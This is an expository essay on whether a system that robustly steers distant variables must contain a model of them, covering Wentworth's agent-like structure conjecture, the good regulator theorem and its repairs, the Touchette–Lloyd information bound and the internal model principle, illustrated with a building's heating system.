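# Must a system that robustly steers distant variables contain a model of them?

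## The question and the senses of "model"

Researchers in cybernetics and control theory have long asked whether a system that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them, and researchers now ask this about AI systems too. A heating system illustrates the question. In the cellar of a large building, a control unit beside the boiler must keep a room on the top floor at 20 °C. The unit can only open or close a valve, which lets hot water into a pipe that feeds the room's radiator.

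Control theory has names for these parts. The room's temperature is the *regulated variable*, the quantity that the system has to bring to a target or hold there. The control unit is the *controller* because it chooses the inputs. The valve, boiler, pipe and radiator make up the *plant*, the part of the world that the controller acts on directly and through which it affects the room. A cold night or an open window is a *disturbance*. An *exosystem* is a process that generates disturbances and runs by itself whatever the controller does, such as the daily rise and fall of the outdoor temperature. The system runs on *error feedback* if a sensor in the room measures the gap between the actual temperature and 20 °C and the unit sets the valve by that gap. The unit's *policy*, a term from machine learning, is the rule that determines the next valve position from everything the unit has received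 and done so far, and from its goal if someone can set one.

Nothing so far requires a model of the building, since a metal strip that bends as it warms, and so breaks an electrical contact, can hold a room near 20 °C on most days. The job gets harder if the pipe is so long that heat arrives an hour late, if the weather changes in ways nobody has seen before, or if people interfere. Perhaps at some point the controller can succeed only if it contains a representation of the pipe, the weather and the people.

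### The agent-like structure conjecture

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gave the question its modern form in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He considers a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space, meaning a few of the many conditions they could be in. For example, the heating keeps the top-floor room within a degree of 20 °C, when it could otherwise be anywhere from freezing to 35 °C. He conjectures that such a system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder. The conjecture is about what successful systems are typically like, so a single exception might not refute it.

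The search process in the conclusion takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. Wentworth leaves open how it finds the plan, and warns against picturing it as listing every possible action and scoring each one. The world model is a data structure that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Both count as structure, in Wentworth's sense, because they are isolated. The search process interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model also has a narrow interface, though Wentworth concedes that nobody knows yet what the queries would look like.

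The idea is older than the 2022 post. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is), asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, traces Wentworth's question back to Garrabrant's. Altair (2024) tried to state the question mathematically in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*.

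The method is to take a class of policies and a class of environments, run every policy in every environment up to some time, score the results, and discard every policy that scores below a threshold. The question is then how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments need to vary, because simple policies can pass if the class is too easy. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, a policy can solve them all by following the left-hand wall.

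Look-up tables are a worse problem. A look-up table lists an action for each possible sequence of observations, and for any policy that does well there could be a table that does exactly as well. But such tables are long. If the room sensor can show 100 different readings and sends one every minute, a table covering a single hour needs about 100⁶⁰ rows, or 10¹²⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description, so that only policies that compress their behaviour qualify. The hoped-for theorem would give a lower bound on a policy's agent structure, based on the policy's description length, its running time and how far it falls short of the ideal score. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", are still undefined.

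A disproof would matter too. Dovetail points out that if the conjecture is essentially false, systems can exist that perform reliably across many environments without having the internal structure of an agent. The group thinks such systems would be less dangerous.

### "Far away" and "robustly"

Wentworth defines distance on a causal graph of the world rather than in metres. In this graph, arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the variables inside it from those outside, so that once someone knows the values on the blanket, further facts about the inside tell them nothing more about the outside. Around the control unit, the blanket consists of the valve command going out and the sensor reading coming in. A wider blanket takes in the boiler and cuts across the pipe and the sensor cable. A wider one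 still passes through the air around the radiator. (Strictly, each variable needs a time attached, since the valve at five o'clock influences the room at six.) The room is distant from the controller because every influence between them has to cross a series of nested blankets. The blankets define only what it means to go further out. They don't give distance as a number of units, as Wentworth explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), because anyone can pack the layers tightly or loosely.

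The layers matter because they lose information. Wentworth's earlier post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) gives the argument. Each layer carries at most as much information about the source as the layer before it. The amount cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and near that limit almost nothing more is lost. Information that reaches a great distance must therefore pass through nearly every layer almost intact. In the building, the flicker of the boiler flame dies out in the pipe, while the heat delivered per hour affects the top floor. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth concluded that a system can steer something distant only through the few quantities that persist over that distance. A model for such a system could therefore leave out nearly everything else.

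Wentworth first used another researcher's wording of the conjecture, which lacked the word "robustly", and added it after a commenter showed why the premise needed it. Without it, the premise is too easy to meet. A clockwork timer that opens the valve for the same hours every night steers the distant room to 20 °C as long as the weather is what the installer expected, yet it has no sensor or search process. The commenter asked for something much harder, a thermostat that holds its temperature while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool the room. A fixed routine would fail against that kind of opposition. The commenter argued that to hit the target anyway, the system has to control the path to the target and offset everything else that acts on it, and that both require prediction. This is a plausible argument that the system needs some sort of predictive ability, but a weaker one that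 it needs a separate component to do the predicting.

Wentworth never defines robustness. Control theorists do, but their requirement is much weaker. *Robust regulation* means that the error still goes to zero, without anyone readjusting the controller, when the plant's parameters change slightly, for instance because the radiator has clogged a little. A theorem about robust regulation therefore doesn't cover a disruption as large as a siege.

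### Five senses of "model"

The word "model" causes more trouble than either of these because researchers use it for at least five different things, and a heating system can have some of them without the others.

In control theory, an *internal model* is a part of the controller that reproduces the dynamics of the exosystem. Here the exosystem is the daily swing of the outdoor temperature, so the internal model would be a part of the control unit that can generate a 24-hour oscillation by itself. Error feedback then adjusts the height and timing of that oscillation. The internal model is a model of the disturbance and need not contain anything about the pipe or the radiator. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, trace the notion back to cybernetics, where *being* a model of something meant behaving like a coarse-grained version of it.

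A *recoverable model* consists of facts about the environment's dynamics that someone can compute from the system's behaviour alone. Suppose the unit accepts orders such as "20 °C by seven o'clock", always meets them, and always starts as late as it can. If it opens the valve at five when the room is at 14 °C, an onlooker can work out, without opening the casing, that the room warms by about three degrees an hour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use "world model" in this sense in *General agents contain world models*. From the policy of an agent that succeeds at many goals, they compute an approximation of the *transition function*, which is the probability of each next state of the environment given the present state and the action. The word "contain" in their title means that the policy determines the model, not that anyone has found the model in a particular place.

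A system has an *encoded variable* if someone can compute the variable's value from the system's internal state. If a voltage in the control unit rises and falls with the outdoor temperature, the unit encodes that temperature. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build their definition on this idea. They require the function that reads off the value to be simple, because a complicated one could do all the interesting computation itself. In practice this function is usually a *probe*, a small predictor that researchers train on a network's internal activations. Li and colleagues call the encoding learned only if no equally simple function can get the value straight from the input. A control unit wired to an outdoor thermometer would fail that test. Even a learned encoding gives only the temperature outside now, not what will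 happen when the valve opens. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions, whereas for Richens and colleagues a world model is a model of exactly those effects.

A *separate model* is a component that represents the world and that other components consult. A control unit has one if its planner tests valve schedules on a small simulation of the building before choosing one. An engineer could replace the simulation with one of the building next door without changing the planner. Wentworth's conjecture is about models in this sense.

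That leaves the *attributed model*, a consistent reading, chosen by an observer, of a system's internal states as beliefs about its environment. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was already willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, where saying so expresses something useful about the state of the machine. Virgo and colleagues make the idea exact. Their thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The observer picks a set of joint states of thermostat and room which the pair, once in it, never leaves, and in all of which the temperature is acceptable. Each thermostat state *x* then gets a belief *B*(*x*), namely all the room states that occur together with *x* in that set. The reading is consistent if beliefs change as a reasoner's would. After an action *a* and a sensor reading *s*, every room state that could have resulted must belong to the belief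 attached to the thermostat's new state *x′*:

update(*B*(*x*), *a*, *s*) ⊆ *B*(*x′*)

They prove, from very few assumptions, that every system that regulates successfully can be read this way. The drawback is that the reading may be uninteresting. For example, a doorstop has only one state, so on this reading it has a single belief that never changes.

### Why one proof does not do for all

The unit that meets its seven o'clock deadlines might get its starting times from a simulation of the building or from a printed card with one row for each starting temperature. The onlooker recovers the same warming rate in both cases, so a theorem that guarantees a recoverable model does not settle whether the unit contains a separate one. Li and colleagues make the same point with noughts and crosses: a table of move sequences can predict every next position perfectly, but it seems unhelpful to say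 that the table has a model of the game.

Conversely, a unit may store the outdoor temperature but never use it, so its behaviour won't reveal the stored value. For this reason, researchers who use probes also use *interventions*, deliberate changes to one variable made to see what follows. Here they would change the stored value and watch the valve. Every successful regulator has an attributed model, so finding one cannot show whether the regulator contains a card or a simulation. Virgo and colleagues read an earlier result of theirs as showing that a system which is a model, in roughly the control theorist's sense, also has one in the attributed sense. The converse does not follow, because the attributed sense is less demanding.

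Even if a system performs optimally, a simple probe may find no model in it. Wentworth told AXRP that an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt everything on the way out, with what looks like pure noise in between.

This is why results about behaviour alone get no credit under the conditions for judging attempts on the conjecture. Wentworth's two examples are the coherence theorems, which say that an agent nobody can exploit acts as if it maximised a utility function, and the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result from cybernetics. Both show at most that a system behaves as though it had a certain internal structure. Dovetail's notes on *Behavior versus structure* illustrate the difference with simple examples. Computing *x* + *x* always gives the same number as computing 2*x*, and two sorting programs always return the same list, but they do so by different methods.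 Wentworth also requires a realistic environment, and rules out any proof that treats the environment as a Markov decision process with no hidden state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, from three years later, would fail both requirements, since it concerns behaviour and assumes an environment that the agent fully observes.

The strictness matters in practice because testing a system shows how it behaves only on the inputs tested, while its structure determines what it does on all the rest. The printed card may work all winter and fail on the first night colder than its last row. Wentworth also wants to use the parts. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) describes the aim of looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then pointing its search process at that target. This could work only if the AI has a search process that engineers can find and redirect, so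 proving that it behaves as if it had one would not be enough.

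## Entropy reduction and the good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that good control requires a model is the good regulator theorem of 1970. It measures success by *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about a variable. If a variable *Z* takes each value *z* with probability *p*(*z*), its entropy in bits is

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Suppose the window in the top-floor room is open on half of all evenings. Before anyone looks, the entropy of its state is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the window were open on only one evening in ten, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, because a guess of "shut" would usually be right. If it were never open, the entropy would be zero.

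*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For two variables *S* and *R* it is

I(*S*;*R*) = H(*S*) − H(*S*|*R*)

where H(*S*|*R*) is the entropy of *S* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *R*. A perfect sensor on the window removes all the uncertainty and so supplies 1 bit. A sensor that gives the wrong reading one time in ten supplies much less. After it reads "open", the window is open with probability 0.9 and shut with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the same amount remains after "shut". The reading therefore carries about 0.53 bits. An error rate of 10% costs almost half of the information.

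### Conant and Ashby's theorem

By 1970 engineers were modeling many systems they wanted to control, such as the air traffic around New York, but they regarded a model as one option among several. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that a model is necessary. They also hoped to found a theoretical neurology. A brain that keeps its owner alive is a regulator, so neurophysiologists could use a general theorem about regulators to work out what to look for.

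Their set-up has a system in state *S*, a regulator that gives a response *R*, and an outcome *Z* determined by a fixed rule, *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). In the building, *S* could be the night's weather, *R* the position of the valve and *Z* the room's temperature in the morning. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities *p*(*R*|*S*), one for each response in each state. It is optimal if it makes H(*Z*) as small as possible.

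Conant and Ashby chose entropy as their measure of success partly because it works even for outcomes with no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. They could have used another measure, such as whether the outcome falls in a set of good outcomes.

Conant and Ashby had in mind regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat once the blood has cooled, which is error feedback. But the cow's skin senses a cold wind before the blood cools, and a thermometer in the brain then shows the temperature rising without falling first. They thought error feedback was inferior because the regulator can react only after an error occurs, so some variation in the outcome always remains. They still held that the theorem covers both.

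The proof is short, and a small example makes it easy to follow. Nights are mild, cold or freezing with equal probability, and the table gives the morning temperature for each position of the valve. (On a mild night the boiler doesn't fire unless the valve is more than half open.)

| Night | Valve shut | Valve half open | Valve fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C |
| Cold | 17 °C | 20 °C | 22 °C |
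| Freezing | 14 °C | 17 °C | 20 °C |

One possible control unit shuts the valve on mild nights, opens it fully on freezing nights, and on cold nights sets it at random to half or fully open. The room ends up at 20 °C with probability 5/6 and at 22 °C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the temperature is 0.65 bits.

The main step of the proof shows that this kind of mixing is never optimal. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome *z*₂, and that *z*₁ is likelier overall. If the regulator gives the first response slightly more often and the second slightly less, the entropy changes at the rate log₂[*p*(*z*₂)/*p*(*z*₁)], which is negative. (If the two outcomes are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers the entropy by making them unequal.) So the regulator wasn't optimal. All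 the responses an optimal regulator gives in any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome, which means the outcome depends on *S* alone. In the example, the unit should always choose half open on cold nights, which brings the entropy down to zero.

An optimal regulator may still respond at random in some states. On a mild night, for example, the room ends up the same whether the valve is shut or half open, so a unit that picks between the two at random is still optimal. Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as unnecessary complexity. For each state, they keep one of the regulator's responses and drop the rest. This leaves the entropy unchanged and makes *R* a function of *S*. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. They conclude that this regulator is a model of the system, because its actions are "merely the system's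 actions as seen through a mapping".

### A very weak sense of "model"

A function can discard information. In the table above, a unit that opens the valve halfway on both mild and cold nights, and fully on freezing ones, is optimal and deterministic, but its response does not distinguish mild nights from cold ones.

A function can also discard everything. Suppose a plumber installs a larger radiator, which can heat the room to 20 °C on a freezing night with the valve only half open, and a mechanical thermostat that cuts off the flow at that temperature:

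| Night | Valve shut | Valve half open | Valve fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Cold | 17 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Freezing | 14 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

The unit can now leave the valve half open permanently. The entropy of the outcome is zero, the response involves no randomness, and a constant is a function of *S*. The unit therefore counts as a model of the weather, although the mutual information between its response and the weather is zero. Someone who watched the valve would learn almost nothing about how the weather affects the room, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a recoverable model either.

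Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes this objection with a golf putter. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle, and the simplest regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. By the theorem's criterion, that fixed angle models the hole's location. Thobani also questions whether a regulator with noiseless responses is simpler, since it could take more work to build than one with a little noise.

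Even with this weak sense of "model", the title overstates the result. It refers to "every" good regulator, but the proof shows only that for each optimal regulator there is an equally good one whose response is a function of *S*. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and say that those are all unnecessarily complex. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the best and simplest regulator must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two match part for part. Such a match is impossible if the response is constant and the system is not.

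The mathematician John Baez had trouble finding the theorem in the original paper because of its notation, and ended up stating his own guess at its core. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". His main complaint is that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of *S*. A wire that passes *S* through unchanged then counts as a model of *S*, however complex the system is.

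The theorem's premises also differ greatly from the conditions in which people want to apply it. The regulator has to be exactly optimal for one rule ψ and one set of probabilities. The premises don't cover robustness, since they include no change to the plant and no unexpected disturbance. Li and colleagues value the idea of defining a model by a match in structure, but they think the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world and see no immediate use for it with neural networks.

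People still cite the theorem despite these problems. Thobani lists papers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that present it as proof that internal models are necessary. In one, the models simulate possible futures. Another gives advice to new graduate students in robotics. Conant and Ashby's proof does not support either paper's use of the theorem.

### Regulators that see only part of the state

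Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. In the first, the regulator no longer sees *S* directly and instead receives an observation *X*. If *X* determines *S* exactly, the original proof still works, and the result is no longer trivial, because a simplest optimal regulator's response to *X* depends only on the value of *S* that *X* reveals.

Usually *X* is only evidence about *S*, so the best response depends on the *posterior*, *P*(*S*|*X*), the probability of each state given the observation. For this case Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. Suppose a clear sky at 5 °C and an overcast sky at 1 °C both imply a 70% chance of frost. The valve position that is best for the room on one evening is then also best on the other. A regulator that maximises expected utility without needless variation therefore gives the same response to any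 two observations with the same posterior. It behaves as if it calculated the posterior and then discarded the observation.

Wentworth was unsure whether this holds for entropy, because a regulator that minimises entropy can't treat each observation separately. If the room is always at 18 °C after a clear evening and always at 22 °C after an overcast one, the temperature's entropy is zero for each kind of evening, but 1 bit across all evenings if the two kinds are equally common.

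Harwood (2025) showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold. Suppose that after some observation the regulator gives response *a* with probability *q* and response *b* otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distribution that would result if the regulator always gave *a* after that observation and the one that would result if it always gave *b*. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and is strictly higher if the parts differ. At least one of these fixed responses therefore gives lower entropy than the random choice, unless both lead to the same distribution, in which case the randomness is unnecessary.

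The same argument applies when two observations have the same posterior but get different responses. The proof also allows some randomness in how *S* and *R* produce *Z*, and it doesn't need the assumption, which Conant and Ashby made for convenience, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Harwood stresses that the theorem is about behaviour. A printed card with one row for each possible observation satisfies it as long as rows with the same posterior show the same valve position. Using the card requires no calculation of probabilities, though whoever printed it may have calculated them.

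In the comments on Harwood's post, a critic objected that the theorem leaves out most of what control engineers mean by regulation, since it doesn't include time and the regulator never observes *Z*. An ordinary room thermostat holds a temperature without modelling anything, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Asked for a practical example, Harwood answered that this is a toy model and that probably no practical example would meet all the objections. For systems that run continuously, Harwood pointed instead to the internal model principle of control theory. Harwood defended the use of entropy. A thermostat could average 25 °C with temperatures spread evenly between −25 °C and 75 °C, but a better one would keep them in a narrow range around 25 °C. Low entropy is therefore often necessary for reaching a goal, but never enough, since a room that is always at 14 °C also has zero entropy.

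### A summary made before the task is known

Only Wentworth's last version implies anything about the inside of the regulator. In this version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first observes *X* and stores a summary, *M*. Later it receives *Y*, which determines its task, and it must respond using only *M* and *Y*. The regulator has to economize on storage, so *M* contains as little information as possible without any loss of performance.

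For example, each evening the control unit measures the outdoor temperature and cloud cover, which together put the risk of frost at 10%, 40% or 70%. At midnight it receives the price of heating the pipes until morning and decides whether to heat them. Frost in cold pipes causes 100 euros of damage, so heating pays if it costs less than 100 euros times the risk. If the price is always 50 euros, the unit should heat the pipes only when the risk is 70%, so its summary needs just two values, one for 70% and one for anything lower. If the price is sometimes 25 euros, the unit should on those nights also heat the pipes when the risk is 40%, and this wider range of tasks forces it to store a separate value for each of the three risks.

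Wentworth's general condition is that for any two different posteriors there must be at least one task for which the best response differs. Given that condition, the proof has two halves. If two observations lead to different posteriors, some task requires different responses to them. The response depends on *X* only through *M*, so the two summaries must differ. If the posteriors are the same, the best response is the same for every task, and a summary with no superfluous information can't distinguish the observations. Therefore

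*M*(*x*) = *M*(*x′*) exactly when *P*(*S*|*x*) = *P*(*S*|*x′*)

(This assumes that the best response is always unique. Wentworth says the result survives without this assumption, but the proof becomes longer.)

This result improves on the 1970 theorem because it places *M* at a known location inside the regulator and determines which distinctions *M* must preserve. The summary most resembles an encoded variable and does not amount to a separate model.

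Part of the distance comes from the theorem's assumption that the regulator has a store, called *M*. The proof establishes only what *M* contains. The code is also arbitrary. The three values could be 1, 2 and 3 in any order, and an engineer would have to know how the rest of the unit responds to them to find out which one stands for 40%. *M* also describes the state of the world on just one evening. The rules for how frost damages pipes, or how one night's weather leads to the next, could be anywhere in the unit or absent from it.

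The requirement of minimal storage also matters, because a unit with spare memory could store the raw temperature and cloud cover and look up the right decision at midnight. It would perform just as well, but its memory would contain no calculated risk. For a neural network, *X* could be the training data, *M* the weights and *Y* a new input. The proof covers only exact optima, so it doesn't apply to a trained network that performs nearly as well as possible with more weights than it needs.

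### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

All the results so far concern optimal regulators. A bound from physics applies to any regulator, good or bad. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared *open-loop* control, in which the response is independent of the system's state, with *closed-loop* control, in which it depends on that state. They proved that each bit of information about the state can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could. If *S* is the state before the response *R*, and *Z* is the state of the same system afterwards, then

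H(*S*) − H(*Z*) ≤ ΔH_open + I(*S*;*R*)

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction the regulator achieves. The term ΔH_open is the largest reduction any fixed response can achieve from any starting distribution of *S*.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) shows why ΔH_open has to be a maximum over all starting distributions. Once the regulator has given a particular response *r*, the probability distribution over states changes, because *r* carries information about the state. A fixed response can lower the entropy of this new distribution by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over all responses gives H(*Z*|*R*) ≥ H(*S*|*R*) − ΔH_open. Not knowing *R* cannot reduce the uncertainty about *Z*, so H(*Z*) ≥ H(*Z*|*R*). Subtracting from H(*S*) gives the bound.

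To illustrate the bound, suppose the window has a motor with one button, which shuts the window if it is open and opens it if it is shut. If the window is open on half of all evenings, the entropy stays at 1 bit whether a unit always presses the button or never does. No fixed response lowers the entropy from any starting distribution, so ΔH_open is zero. A unit with a perfect sensor can press the button when the window is open and otherwise leave it alone. The window then always ends up shut, so the unit has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

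With the sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the window ends up shut on 90% of evenings. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the unit has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much as the sensor supplies. But if the window starts out open on only one evening in five, the same sensor supplies 0.36 bits and the entropy falls by only 0.25 bits.

In proportional control, the correction is a fixed fraction of the measured error, and the controller uses its information fully only if that fraction is right. Suppose the room's deviation from its target and the sensor's noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects for the whole reading gains nothing, because it replaces the deviation with the sensor's noise. One that corrects for half of the reading lowers the entropy by half a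 bit, the most the bound allows. Touchette and Lloyd show that the best fraction in general is *P*/(*P* + *N*), where *P* is the variance of the deviation and *N* that of the noise. A well-tuned controller therefore encodes a fact about its surroundings in a single number. An engineer could calculate that number from a model of the weather or find it by turning a knob until the room is steady.

In chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly, control can be impossible without information. If every available response doubles the spread of possible states, each step adds 1 bit of entropy, and the controller needs at least 1 bit of new information per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

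### From bits of optimisation to bits of information

The bound also sets a minimum on information. If a regulator removes more entropy than ΔH_open, its response must carry information about the state at least equal to the excess. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (December 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the bound this way as a step towards the agent structure problem. Some reductions in entropy require no information. Earplugs, for example, lower the noise that reaches the ear without measuring it. Noise-cancelling headphones lower it further by measuring the incoming sound and producing its inverse.

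The post illustrates the bound with a game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string too. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy, which starts at 5 bits. A player who sees nothing can get it down to 4.94 bits by always entering the same string, such as 11111. A player who sees the first digit can reach 4.85 bits, one who sees two digits can reach about 4.64, and one who sees all five can reach zero.

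The bound is loose here because of how Touchette and Lloyd define ΔH_open. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would remove 1 bit without seeing any of the string. ΔH_open is therefore 1 bit, even though a player without information removes only 0.06 bits in the actual game. If a player reduces the entropy to zero, the theorem implies that the player's entries carry at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string. The player who sees a single digit removes 0.15 bits, which is too little for the theorem to imply that their entries carry any information about the string.

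A more serious limit for steering distant variables is that the theorem covers only one step. A system that controls something far away usually acts many times before the outcome occurs. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. That version establishes only that some strategy exists whose advantage over open-loop control is no greater than the sum of the information in its individual responses. Other strategies may exceed that sum, because it leaves out the links between earlier measurements and the present response. The control unit might, for example, set the valve at six o'clock based on a reading it took at five. Touchette and Lloyd address this by making every term conditional on the controller's past states, so that the information term includes only new information.

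Even where the bound applies, information in an action is not enough to make a model. According to the LessWrong post, mutual information with the environment is probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient. In the game, a player who sees the whole string could enter its opposite, 10011 for 01100. The entries would carry all 5 bits, but they would never match, and the entropy of the output would stay at 5 bits.

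The bound also does not depend on whether the outcome is the desired one. A window sensor that is always wrong still supplies a full bit of information, since its readings determine the window's state exactly. A unit that presses the button whenever this sensor reads "open" would leave the window open every evening, and the entropy would still be zero. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* addresses this by replacing entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outcomes is from a goal distribution. The new bound has the same form, plus a correction term that its proof cannot remove.

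That adds the goal but not the dynamics. The unit that shuts the window can be just a wire from the sensor to the motor's button. Under the test of Li and colleagues, the wire does not count as having learned anything. Its signal indicates whether the window is open, but nothing in the unit represents what the button does. If someone disconnected the motor, the signal would carry as many bits about the window as before.

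## The internal model principle for linear systems

Control theorists proved the *internal model principle* in the 1970s. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, it covers controllers that run continuously, measure their own results and must cope with changes in the plant. It holds for linear systems, in which doubling every cause doubles every effect. According to the principle, some controllers must contain an internal model, but that model can be as small as a single number.

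### Three ways to control one room

Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the top-floor room is above 20 °C, so that the target is *x* = 0. Let *u* be the valve's opening relative to its usual position. The room then obeys

*x′* = −*a x* + *b u* + *d*

where *x′* is the rate at which *x* changes, in degrees per hour. The number *a* measures how quickly the room loses extra heat, *b* is the strength of the radiator, and *d* is the disturbance, say the heat from a bank of computers that never goes off. Take *a* = *b* = *d* = 1. If the valve stays in its usual position, the room settles one degree too warm.

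With *proportional feedback* at a gain of 9, meaning *u* = −9*x*, the equation becomes *x′* = −10*x* + 1, and the room settles at *x* = 0.1. A gain of 99 would leave 0.01. No finite gain reduces the error to zero, because the valve departs from its usual position only while there is an error. According to Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), it was known by the 1930s that error feedback alone makes the final error small only if the gain is high. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, list two general drawbacks of feedback: it passes sensor noise into the system and can make the system unstable.

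*Feedforward* control measures the disturbance, not the room temperature. The unit measures the computers' heat output and sets *u* = −*d*, which cancels the heat exactly. Then a plumber fits a slightly larger radiator, so that *b* = 1.1. Closing the valve by one unit now removes 1.1 degrees per hour, and the room settles at *x* = −0.1. The unit never corrects this error because it has no sensor in the room.

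*Integral control* adds one number, *z*, which accumulates the error over time:

*z′* = *x*,  *u* = −9*x* − 25*z*

If the system settles, *z* stops changing, which happens only when *x* = 0. This is true whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *d*. Setting *x* and *x′* to zero in the room's equation gives the final value of *z* as *d*/(25*b*), which is 0.04 with the old radiator and about 0.036 with the new one. The valve settles at −*d*/*b*, which cancels the disturbance whichever radiator is installed.

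The table gives the final error in degrees after one change at a time.

| Change | Proportional | Feedforward | With integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger radiator (*b* = 1.1) | 0.09 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Leakier room (*a* = 2) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| More computers (*d* = 2) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The system settles as long as *b* > 0 and *a* + 9*b* > 0. This wide range even includes rooms with a slightly negative *a*, where the temperature would move further and further from the target without control.

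Integral action is widespread in industry. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills. Of the regulatory controllers surveyed, 97% used PID control, which combines terms proportional to the error, its integral and its rate of change.

### The theorem

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear system can be robustly regulated only if the controller receives feedback of the regulated variable and the feedback loop contains a suitably duplicated copy of the exosystem's dynamics. In the example, the exosystem is the bank of computers, and its dynamics are *d′* = 0. The integrator is the copy because *z′* = 0 when the error is zero, and it models the fact that the disturbance stays constant.

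Davison (1976) reached the same conclusion in *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems* by splitting every robust controller into two devices. The *servocompensator* takes in the error and contains the copies. The *stabilizing compensator* serves only to stabilize the whole loop. In the unit above, 25*z* comes from the servocompensator and 9*x* from the stabilizing compensator.

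Several hypotheses stand behind the theorem. The plant is linear and its coefficients don't change with time, apart from the changes against which the controller has to be robust. The exosystem is linear too. It has the form *w′* = *Sw*, where *w* is a list of numbers and *S* a fixed matrix. KTH's *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a textbook chapter from the technical university in Stockholm, gives two typical cases. A constant obeys *w′* = 0. A sinusoid, a smooth and regular swing, needs a pair of numbers:

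*w*₁*′* = *ω w*₂,  *w*₂*′* = −*ω w*₁

The matrix fixes the frequency *ω*. The height and timing of the swing depend only on the pair's starting values, so the controller's designer need not know them.

The signals must also not die away, which means that *S* has no eigenvalue with a negative real part. If someone opens an oven once, the heat is gone by evening, and any stable loop then returns to its target without a model of the oven. *Loop stability* means that plant and controller together would come to rest from any starting point if the disturbance and the target were both zero.

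The proofs differ most in what they assume about robustness. Francis and Wonham consider small changes of specified types in the system's parameters. Davison allows any change in the plant's parameters, however large, that leaves the loop stable. Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, builds this into the definition of a robust controller, which must regulate every plant that it stabilises. (MIMO stands for "multiple input, multiple output".) None of them lets the exosystem's dynamics vary. Parts of the controller may drift, such as the gains of 9 and 25, but the integrator has to remain an integrator. If *z* leaks by 1% an hour, the room settles 0.0004 degrees too warm, an error that is too small to notice but not zero.

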